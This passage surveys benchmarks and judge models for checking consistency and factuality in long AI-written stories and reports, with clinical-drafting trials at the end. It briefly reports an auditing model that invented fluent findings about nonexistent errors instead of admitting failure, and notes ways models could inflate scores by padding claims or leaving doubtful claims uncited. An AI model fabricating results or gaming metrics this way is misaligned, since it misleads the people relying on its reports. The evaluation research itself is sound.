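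Steady chapter scores are hard to interpret too. *CreAgentive* (2025) reports overall scores between 8.1 and 8.3, and coherence scores between 7.9 and 8.1, from chapter 20 to chapter 250 of very long stories. The system may have maintained its quality for 250 chapters. But a judge that gives about 8 to any competent chapter would produce the same scores, even if the story had been repeating itself since chapter 60. Researchers could check by replacing chapter 200 with a well-written chapter from another book. If the coherence score barely changed, the steady scores would be very weak evidence that the story stayed coherent.

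Chapter scores also miss faults that no single chapter contains, such as a clear and accurate chapter 9 that repeats most of chapter 3.

### Stories of up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen tested much longer stories, with targets from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Above 10,000 words, they compared two ways of writing chapter by chapter from a fixed outline. In the first, the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter and sees only that summary when it writes the next. In the second, which is their own method, the model keeps structured notes on characters, past events and plot promises not yet fulfilled. It can also search earlier chapters and correct them.

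They measured consistency by having a judge model list contradictions, but first had to fix a problem with the usual measure, errors per 10,000 words. When the judge read whole stories by an earlier version of their system, it found only about 1.5 times as many errors in 50,000-word stories as in 20,000-word ones, so the error rate fell by about 40%. The judge was probably missing more errors in the longer stories, which made them look more consistent than they were.

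Wan and Chen have the judge read the whole story but report a contradiction only if it shows up in roughly the last 10,000 words, so the judge has a similar amount of text to search for errors at every length. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words in that final part.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
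| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With the summary, the error rate rose by 29% for DeepSeek and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna between the shortest and longest stories. It rose much less with the notes. Even at a steady rate of 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, though, a 100,000-word novel would have about 72. The true number may be lower, since early chapters have less text to contradict and some of the errors the judge reports may not be real.

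The stories' WritingBench scores hardly reflect the rise in errors. They stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length, with both models and both methods. DeepSeek's score with the summary rose from 8.95 to 8.96 while contradictions became more common. The judge doesn't give everything a 9, because a different system's 10,000-word stories got 4.9. But a developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that DeepSeek's novels are as good as its short stories, with either method.

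No human readers took part in the comparison. Writing a 100,000-word story with the notes cost about $1.32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the rate Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid their experts, having one person read it would cost more than $800.

*AutoFiction*, a project presented at a 2026 machine-learning workshop, lets readers review 41 AI-generated books and comment on chapters or individual paragraphs. Early readers found interesting descriptions and concepts but common weaknesses too. The platform also records reading time, which could help show where people lose interest. A judge model can't provide that information because it processes the whole text however dull it is. But people who choose to read AI-written novels may be more forgiving than most readers, and those who give up early can't report what goes wrong in the final chapters.

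## How can contradictions and forgotten details be found?

The novels in the previous section scored about 9 out of 10 while contradicting themselves dozens of times, so attention to detail needs its own measurement. Consider a very short story:

> Ines locked the lighthouse on Monday and gave its only key to her brother, who took the ferry to the mainland. That night a storm closed the harbour. On Thursday the lamp failed while a trawler was drifting towards the rocks. Ines ran up the path, took the key from her coat and opened the door. She relit the lamp, and the trawler turned away. Her brother came home on Sunday, when the ferries started again.

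The story is fluent and well organised, with a danger, a rescue and a quiet ending, but Ines can't have the key on Thursday. A reader can judge fluency one sentence at a time and organisation from an outline, but has to compare the fourth sentence with the first to find this error. In a full-length story, those sentences might be 5,000 words apart.

### ConStory-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench in *Lost in Stories* to count such errors. They collected stories and writing requests from seven public datasets and used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite them as 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One prompt is for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late-night delivery.

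The prompts cover four tasks. In 751 prompts, the model invents a story from a minimal setup, in 432 it continues an opening, in 422 it expands an outline, and in 395 it fills in the story between a given beginning and ending. Most models made more errors when inventing a story from a minimal setup than in any other task.

The benchmark divides consistency errors into five categories and 19 types.

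| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | A character's blue eyes become emerald |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements | A midsummer day turns snowy |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities | A character doesn't recognise an old friend |
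| World and setting | Core rules, social norms, geography | Someone casts three major spells when one should exhaust her |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style | "I" becomes "he" in the middle of a scene |

A program called ConStory-Checker looks for the errors, with o4-mini as the judge:

1. It scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might contradict something.
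2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions in the story, the type of error and the reasoning.
4. It outputs the results in a standard format, so that another program can count them.

The quotations let a person check a verdict without rereading the story, and question some of the five examples that Li and colleagues present as successes. The change from blue eyes to emerald is a clear error. But in another example, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and later describes "a night when the opera house was alive with anticipation", which could be a memory from before it fell into ruin. In a third, a hitchhiker started "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later claims to have been travelling for about six years. The checker flagged a contradiction between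 ten years and six, but both statements are true if the conversation takes place in 1996.

Judge models can also invent errors. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and asked a model to find those in 60 of them. When the model had to check too many papers at once, it wrote fluent findings about nonexistent errors that resembled the planted ones, instead of reporting that it had failed. A program can catch this by searching the document for each quotation in the findings. A search wouldn't help with the opera house, where the quotations are real but the interpretation is doubtful. For that kind of mistake, *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) has a judge review each reported conflict again, with a stricter standard of evidence, and drop claims that the text doesn't support.

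### Adjusting for length

A longer story has more chances to go wrong, so the main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

error density = errors / words × 10,000.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with five stories.

| Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |

There are 6 errors in 32,800 words, or 1.83 per 10,000. They give this figure as the answer, but define a model's overall score as the average of its stories' densities, which here is 7.17 / 5 = 1.43. The choice matters most when some stories are very short. One error in the 800-word story would raise the average of the densities from 1.43 to 3.93, but the combined figure only from 1.83 to 2.13.

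The next table shows some of the results. The average rank comes from a separate comparison of the models on each prompt, and lower is better.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average rank | Words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 3.1 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.8 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.9 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
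| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 8.5 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 5.5 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 17.6 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 18.1 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The difference in error density between LongWriter-Zero and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on how one averages. LongWriter-Zero looks clearly worse by one average, but dividing errors per story by words per story gives 0.40 for LongWriter-Zero and 0.41 for Claude.

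A model can also avoid contradictions by saying little. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long and nowhere near the 8,000 words requested. Error density corrects for this only when there are errors to count, since a flawless 800-word story and a flawless 8,000-word one both score zero. The ranking therefore uses

words / (1 + errors),

which gives these two stories 800 and 8,000 points. This formula favours length, sometimes too much. A 13,000-word story with one contradiction gets 6,500 points and beats a flawless story of 6,000 words.

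*ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same checker, recommends reading error density together with output length. But even a full-length story can avoid contradictions by being vague, because if it never mentions ages, dates or eye colours, there is little to contradict. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) deals with this by separately scoring how much of the planned story the model produced, how consistent the story is, and how richly it develops.

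### Why the same kind of story can have 0.1 errors or 5

GPT-5's result amounts to one error in about eleven stories. Wan and Chen used 100 of the same benchmark's prompts with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go. A newer OpenAI model is very unlikely to contradict itself almost 50 times as often. The newer judge probably detects far more of the real errors and also flags some false ones.

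The number of errors found depends on the instructions as well as the judge. Wan and Chen told the judge to look only at the end of a story, an instruction that relies on a marker in the text. They ran the judge on 20 stories without the marker and again with every chapter marked, then checked all the reported errors by hand. The judge found about 38% of the confirmed errors without the marker and 91% with it. The share of its reports that were correct hardly changed.

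*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and reported an error density of only 0.185 for its own writing system, which runs on GPT-5. This figure can't be used to tell whether that system is better than Wan and Chen's, because error densities, like WritingBench scores, are comparable only under the same judge and instructions.

The counts also leave out repeated errors. Wan and Chen point out that the released ConStory code counts the types of error in each story, not individual errors, so if a hero's eyes change colour five times, that counts as one error.

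### Planting errors to test the checker

To find out how many errors a checker misses, researchers need stories whose errors they already know. Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies, 200 in each of five categories. They gave the stories to the checker and to two professional web novelists. Recall is the share of planted errors that each found, and precision is the share of reported errors that were planted.

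| | Checker | Novelists (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, characterisation | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Recall, facts and details | 62.5% | 6.8% |
| Recall, timeline and plot | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| Recall, world and setting | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| Recall, narrative and style | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Recall, all | 55.0% | 13.9% |
| Precision, all | 88.4% | 66.0% |

The checker missed 45% of the planted errors, and the novelists missed about 86% (though elsewhere in the paper their recall is 17.1%). Li and colleagues conclude that the checker "substantially outperforms human expert judgment", but the novelists earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days. Even if they worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes per story to read it, find the errors, copy out both quotations for each error and explain it. The result shows that hurried people miss most contradictions, which is useful to know because many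 real readers hurry, but it is weak evidence of how a careful editor would do.

The precision figure is also hard to apply to ordinary stories. The checker reported 72 errors that weren't among the planted ones, or 0.36 per story. If all of these were false alarms and the checker produced them at the same rate everywhere, GPT-5's stories should have averaged at least 0.36 reported errors, but they averaged 0.09. Some of the 72 were therefore probably real mistakes that the Qwen model made without being asked to, and the checker's true precision on that test may be higher than 88%. But on stories with almost no errors, even a few false alarms could make up most of the reported errors.

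In a more controlled test, Wan and Chen inserted pairs of plainly contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with up to about 101,000 words between the two statements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found and correctly categorized 119 of the 120 contradictions, and distance made no difference. A weaker judge they had tried earlier found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones.

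They also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge called six of these pairs contradictions of the type it was looking for. A judge with nearly perfect recall can still raise false alarms, which a test that plants only errors wouldn't reveal. The planted statements were also conspicuous, so we can't infer from the 119 out of 120 how many subtle contradictions the judge would find.

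Planted errors need to be checked, because the model that plants them can fail. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) had a model write contradictions into sets of documents and showed 140 of them to two expert annotators. The annotators recognised 84 of the 100 contradictions that lay within one document or between two, and the researchers judged the other 16 to be real. But the annotators recognised only 17 of the 40 "conditional" contradictions. If many of those 40 weren't real contradictions, a checker that correctly ignored them would lose points.

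### Which errors occur, and where

Li and colleagues found that most errors concern facts or time, including about 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. Their checker detects style problems less reliably, but correcting for that wouldn't change how the error types rank. Wan and Chen's newer judge put about two-thirds of the errors in stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go into the same two categories. Since two different judges gave similar results, this finding is fairly solid.

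The evidence that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story is weaker. The benchmark's paper places most of them between 40% and 60% of the way through, but it relies on average positions, and errors spread evenly over the whole story would also have an average position of 50%. The averages for seven types of error are as follows.

| Type | Fact first appears | Contradiction | Average gap |
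|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Core rules | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Memory | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

Only two of the seven averages fall between 40% and 60%. Two points picked at random in a story would on average lie 33% and 67% of the way through, with a gap of 33%. The reported contradictions come earlier than that. Models may make more mistakes in the first half, or the checker may miss more in the second. The short gap for perspective is more informative, because it suggests that a model slips from "I" to "he" when it loses track within a scene, not because it forgot something from chapters ago.

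Figures for individual models can be based on very few errors. GPT-5's error rate for world and setting works out to only five or six errors in 1,990 stories, so its average positions for these errors are almost meaningless.

Errors also tended to occur where the model was less certain of the next token. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where each p is the probability of one possible next token. If a model gives "blue" and "green" 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.29. In stories by two small Qwen models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text.

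They suggest that a writing system could check itself whenever entropy rises. The idea is reasonable, but they didn't test how many errors this would catch or how often it would flag correct text. Passages with errors also tend to contain names, dates and numbers, which are harder to predict even when they are right, so a fairer comparison would use correct passages with the same kinds of detail.

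Finally, some types of error occur together. Stories with more factual errors also tended to have more errors in characterisation (a correlation of 0.30), setting (0.26) and time (0.18), while style errors were almost unrelated to the rest. Forgetting one fact about a character may well cause several mistakes. But a judge can also create this pattern by reporting one mistake several times. In Wan and Chen's test, the judge reported each planted contradiction under an average of about four error types.

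### How a detail gets lost

Wan and Chen traced a few contradictions back to their source. In one fantasy novel, a magic stone sings when its owner meets a fellow hero in chapter 2, and again in chapter 3. The model was writing from a running summary. By chapter 8, the singing had become "humming" in the summary, which also stated that the stone had never sung for its owner. Chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time in ages. Repeated paraphrasing had changed the detail, even though the summary had room for it at more than 2,600 words.

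Their own system, which keeps structured notes, avoided that mistake but made another. In a horror story, it called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 onwards. The system had recorded the new name in its notes, which carried the error into later chapters. It made only 0.1 to 2.3 corrections per story on average.

### Plot holes that need inference

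Changed names and eye colours are easy to spot once the two passages are side by side. The error in the lighthouse story is a little harder to spot, because the reader has to work out from the word "only" that Ines doesn't have the key.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) built a test of such plot holes from human-written stories, mostly old tales. A language model divides a story into three acts, picks a fact from the first, and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if the fact is that the lighthouse has only one key, the later acts would come from a version in which Ines has a spare.

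After automatic filtering, people checked about 300 of these stories and accepted 207. The researchers mixed these with 207 unaltered stories, and the full set averaged 731 words per story. Nine English students who read a sample correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched them. On a second set of stories, of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model scored 61%, and most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

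These models are old, and the judge in Wan and Chen's test would probably do much better. But that test used explicit contradictions, so it can't confirm that newer judges have solved the harder problem.

The students mostly overlooked details, while the models reported contradictions that weren't there, for example when a character bluffed or pretended to be kind, or when a fairy tale contained magic. The models also made mistakes about which characters were still alive.

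Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector on modern retellings of the tales by language models. It flagged 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model, and 14% of the originals. Some retellings, for instance, kept a talking horse but moved it to a modern setting where nobody found it odd. The benchmark treats the originals as free of plot holes, so the 14% is a useful baseline. Human authors do make such mistakes, though. Conan Doyle, for example, put Dr Watson's war wound in two different places.

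Other tests focus on contradictions that must be inferred. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses stories that open with a fact, such as Jack having been bald for ten years, avoid the subject for several sentences, and end with a line that conflicts with it. If the last line said that Jack combed his hair, it would neither repeat nor negate "bald", so a search for clashing words would miss the contradiction.

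*PRELUDE* (2025) presents the task of judging whether an invented backstory for a character fits an entire novel. Some conflicts are local, such as a backstory in which Eustace Scrubb is born in London when in the Narnia novel he was born in Cambridge. Others depend on the whole book. In one backstory, a general from a historical novel learns magical speed, but no general in the novel ever uses magic. No single sentence contradicts that backstory, so a checker that has to quote two clashing passages would miss the conflict.

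### Contradictions that belong in the story

Some contradictions in fiction are intentional. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) describes narrators who admit they were too drunk to remember properly, and others whose account conflicts with another character's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish mistakes from intentional contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending, so a model could lose points for writing a good unreliable narrator.

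A checker also has to track what each character knows as well as what is true, because characters can be wrong about their own world. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. The story is consistent if Leo later looks in the drawer, but not if he goes straight to the book, because he doesn't know the key was moved.

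A strict definition removes many false alarms. *When Stories Evolve* counts a step in a story as inconsistent only if the earlier text clearly establishes a fact, the new text clearly establishes a conflicting one about the same thing at the same time, and nothing explains the change. Ines's key meets all three conditions. Leo's search of the drawer doesn't, and neither does the opera house, which could have been lively at one time and ruined at another. The drunk narrator is harder to judge because the definition doesn't consider whether the author intended the conflict. A human editor who sees both quotations and some of the surrounding story can often tell if it was intended.

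## How can long factual and professional documents be checked?

A report can be internally consistent and still be wrong. If the street-lamp report overstates the savings by the same amount on every page, a search for contradictions won't find the error, but a comparison with the electricity bills will. Checking facts therefore requires something outside the document, such as an expert's version of it or the sources it cites.

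### ExpertLongBench

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 assignments of 11 kinds from nine fields, including law, medicine, chemistry and finance. Each assignment comes with a human-written reference text. Specialists wrote or validated a rubric for each kind of assignment. The rubric for summaries of legal cases has 26 items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought, and took more than ten hours to write.

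Their scoring method, CLEAR, turns both texts into checklists and compares those:

1. For most tasks, GPT-4o reads the expert's text and extracts whatever it contains on each rubric item. If there is nothing, it enters "N/A".
2. A cheaper model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same with the document under test.
3. For each item, GPT-4o decides whether the document's entry contains everything in the expert's entry, and whether the expert's entry contains everything in the document's.
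4. A program calculates the share of items that pass each test and combines the two shares into one score.

Suppose the expert's entry for savings is "£18,000 a year from 2028". A document that gives only "£18,000 a year" counts towards precision because it contains nothing beyond the expert's entry, but it doesn't count towards recall because it leaves out the date. A document that gives the full entry and also mentions a grant counts towards recall but not precision, even if the grant is real. A document that gives "£28,000 a year" counts towards neither.

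F1, the combined score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is easiest to follow with the usual definitions, in which precision is the share of the items given that are correct, and recall is the share of the items required that the document gets right. If a report gives 8 items, 6 of them correct, and the expert's list has 10, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. Then

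F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The first version of *ExpertLongBench* tested 11 models, and the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 26.8 out of 100. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference covers 15 models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 33.4. Both models have since had successors, so neither score shows what current models can do.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has more recent scores for legal work such as contract review and research memos. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model users criticised for its terse prose, leads with 41.4%, up from 36.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 26.5%. The tasks and scoring differ from ExpertLongBench's, so the difference between ExpertLongBench's 33.4 and *DAYJOB*'s 41.4 doesn't measure progress.

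### How to read a low F1

CLEAR lowers a document's score for harmless differences in detail as well as for errors, so an F1 of 33.4 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the document is wrong. In the first version's results, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.4 and the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.2. Perhaps the tasks were too hard for both models, but a strict comparison of entries could also hide a real difference between them.

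The coverage results are more worrying. Models filled in over 67% of the required items, correctly or not. For summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, outputs that covered more items tended to have a lower F1. Someone who checked such a summary by looking for the expected headings would find it nearly complete.

Most of the assignments are also short. The expert's text averages over 1,000 tokens in only two of the 11 tasks, and under 200 in five. The longest is a lawyer's statement of facts, at about 5,200 tokens. No model in the first version reached an F1 of 8 on it. That task also has the longest inputs, so output length may not be the main difficulty.

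Extracting items takes more work than showing a judge the expert's text, but the simpler method has performed poorly. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges an expert-checked reference and pairs of answers averaging 250 to 300 words. The best judge, o1-mini, matched the annotators' verdicts 60.9% of the time, compared with 79.9% for people with doctorates. The judges were old models and newer ones may do better, but reports are much longer than these answers and may be harder to judge.

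Checklists don't remove disagreement between experts either. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts evaluated models' answers to business decision tasks with a checklist, with a rubric and by ranking them directly. The Kendall correlation between different experts was 0.43 with the checklist and 0.34 with direct ranking. Ignoring ties, they put about 71% of pairs in the same order with the checklist and 67% with direct ranking.

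### One serious error among many correct items

F1 gives every item the same weight. For example, two reports on street lamps could be scored against an expert's list of ten items. Report C covers all ten but gives the yearly savings as ten times the true figure. Report D leaves out four minor items and gets the other six right.

| | Items given | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
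| Report C | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Report D | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Report C scores higher, but a council that trusted it could approve a project it can't afford. One remedy is to weight items by importance, and *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes a factuality score that does this. But even if the savings figure counted five times as much as any other item, Report C would still get 9 of 14 points. For a document that people will act on, it seems safer to name the critical items in advance and report separately how many documents have an error in at least one of them.

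### Checking one claim at a time

Often there is no expert's version to compare a document with, but a checker can split the document into single claims, look for evidence on each, and count how many the evidence supports. *ElementCheck* (2026) credits FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, as the first method to check long texts this way. FActScore looks each claim up in a fixed source such as Wikipedia. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has a language model search the web for evidence on each claim.

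The share of supported claims is a form of precision, so a model can raise it by writing very little. SAFE therefore adds a form of recall. The evaluator chooses a target number of claims, K, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. If a report makes 50 claims, 40 of them supported, and K is 100, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53.

However, this lets a model raise its score by padding. If it adds 60 trivial but true claims, such as that street lamps give light at night, precision rises to 100/110 = 0.91, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.95. The ten unsupported claims remain, and the councillor has more to read before reaching them.

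Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. For example, a careless split of "If prices stay at their 2025 level, LEDs would save the council £18,000 a year" drops the condition, leaving a claim that is false if prices fall. *DecMetrics* (2025) restores missing context to each claim before scoring it. It also checks whether each claim can be verified, because a model could otherwise lose points for an example or a hypothetical.

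*ElementCheck* checks factual elements within whole sentences to avoid most of the splitting, which it describes as unstable and resource-intensive. *TriQua* (2026) also aims to combine fine-grained checks with context. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI agent extracts statements from a report and keeps the surrounding passage and the original task as context. It searches for evidence on each statement, whether or not the statement has a citation, and labels it right, wrong or unknown.

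These checks don't catch a bad argument made of true claims. A report could correctly state that a neighbouring town cut its lighting bill by 60%, and that this council has 2,000 lamps, without mentioning that the neighbour's old lamps were far less efficient than this council's. Each claim would pass, but the reader would expect savings that the council can't achieve. A checker has to consider the whole document to judge whether a recommendation follows from the evidence.

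### How DeepResearch Bench scores reports

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. People with doctorates or more than five years' experience proposed the tasks. The benchmark scores the quality of the report with one method, RACE, and its citations with another, FACT.

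In RACE, a judge model first decides how much four qualities should count for the task: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. It then writes weighted criteria for each quality and scores the report and a reference report on all of them. If T is the report's weighted score and R is the reference's, the final score is

T / (T + R),

multiplied by 100. A report that scores 7.2 against a reference's 8.0 gets 47.4, and one that equals the reference gets 50. The formula squeezes large differences into a small range. Even a perfect 10 against that reference would get only 55.6.

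FACT extracts each statement that has a citation, downloads the cited page, and has a smaller judge model decide whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that pass. FACT also measures the average number of supported citations per report. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other figures.

| System, early 2025 | RACE | Citation accuracy | Supported citations | Unsupported citations |
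|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 41 | about 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31 | about 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32 | about 2 |

Gemini had by far the most supported citations, but its average report also contained about 25 unsupported ones. The count of supported citations isn't adjusted for length, so a longer report can raise it just by citing more.

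Gemini's lead in RACE is hard to interpret because the reference reports also came from Gemini Deep Research, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system that is compared with its own earlier reports should score close to 50, whatever their quality.

The human check used 50 Chinese tasks and four systems. RACE agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Removing all the weights barely changed agreement (71.1%), but removing the reference report lowered it to 66.6%. Du and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between average RACE scores and average human scores, but with only four systems this is weak evidence. A plain prompt reached a correlation of 0.989 even though it agreed with the experts on only 58.9% of pairs.

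Newer systems score well above the references, which date from April 2025. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch, which means the judge gave its reports nearly 1.4 times as many points as the references. On a ten-point scale, that doesn't leave much room for higher scores. The judge has also changed since the launch. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) used the official evaluation with GPT-5.5, so a score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from the launch.

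DeepResearch Bench II drops the comparison with an old AI report. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) says the benchmark has 132 tasks based on investigative articles by experts, and 9,430 rubric items that took more than 400 hours of expert review. The score is the share of items a report passes, and DuMate-DeepResearch reached 61.95%. *DRBench Pro* also measures coverage, with items built from Wikipedia. Its score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, so a report with 80% breadth and 40% depth would get √(0.8 × 0.4) = 57%. The best of 16 agents scored about the same. But with roughly 300 items per task, a report that covered them all might be far longer than readers want.

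### What the scores leave out

RACE's judge compares two reports without opening their sources, so it can miss a false figure in a well-written paragraph. Judges also sometimes mistake tidy organisation for depth, as Qwen3-Max did with the chemistry report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found this error in some of the 52 wrong verdicts it examined on hard cases. FACT does open the sources, but it checks only cited statements, so a model could raise its citation accuracy by leaving its most doubtful claims uncited.

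FACT also tests whether a page supports a statement, but the page may be wrong. If the street-lamp report cites a manufacturer's brochure for a lamp's lifetime, the citation can be accurate even if the lifetime is exaggerated. In *CompareDR*, Wu and colleagues have the judge give two verdicts on each claim, one on whether the original citation supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. A citation that doesn't support the claim fails even if other sources do, and a page that won't load doesn't count as a contradiction. Pages that won't load are also a problem for FACT, and *AgentDisCo* (2026) left FACT out for that reason.

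Checking only that a cited source exists and is on topic can miss claims that the source doesn't support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models, and for 12 of them more than 94% of the links worked. The pages were usually on topic, but the share of claims they supported ranged from 24% for the weakest model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which covers biomedical research, nearly every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of them didn't support the claim. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

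### When professionals correct the draft

A professional who receives a draft has to decide whether to sign it. Measuring how much work the decision takes and how good the signed version is reflects real use better than scoring the draft alone.

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial at a Japanese eye department. Eight doctors edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, and nine wrote the same documents from a template. Specialists rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it was produced.

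| | Edited AI draft | Doctor alone | Unedited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letters | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Scoring only the drafts would have ranked the AI below the doctors without showing that its drafts could help them write better documents. The gain from edited drafts was statistically clear only for the referral letters. One specialist rated all the documents for each patient, and the raters often guessed correctly which group a document came from.

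The drafts didn't clearly save time. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one, and editing a referral took almost a minute more, but either difference could be due to chance. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, now old model, and better drafts might save more time. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people writing audio descriptions, found that good drafts cut the time by more than half while poor ones saved little.

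Even a good draft has to be checked. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content but didn't feel they had saved time, because they were responsible for all of it. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians finished AI-assisted notes hours earlier than their conventional ones, but spent about the same time actively editing each kind.

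The share of a draft that people change is easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a tool could look much better or worse depending on who tested it. Many edits also don't correct errors. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described shortening wordy drafts and replacing informal language. And a physician may leave a note untouched because it is correct or because they didn't read it closely.

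Counting additions and deletions separately is more informative. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274, which suggests that the drafts' main fault was omission. A claim-by-claim check would give such a draft high precision because it examines only the claims the draft contains. The review *For the record* points out that omissions may also be particularly hard for people to spot, since the editor has to recognise what is absent.

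These medical documents are much shorter than a council report. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) tracked the writing of a longer document, a climate report that 13 authors wrote with an AI assistant. They went through 104 versions and spent about 46.5 hours logged in, or 3.5 hours each. An AI-generated draft had 26 references and the final report had 67, so at least 41 of the final references weren't in that draft. The hours include some idle time and leave out work outside the tool. They alone can't show how long the authors would have needed without AI.

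A council could run a similar test on the street-lamp report. Officers would receive unlabelled drafts from two models and edit each until they were willing to sign it. The council would record how long they took and how many of their changes corrected errors, filled gaps or only altered the style. An engineer would then check the signed versions, because editors can keep a draft's mistakes along with its wording. The council could also plant a few wrong figures in the drafts and count how many remained in the signed versions.

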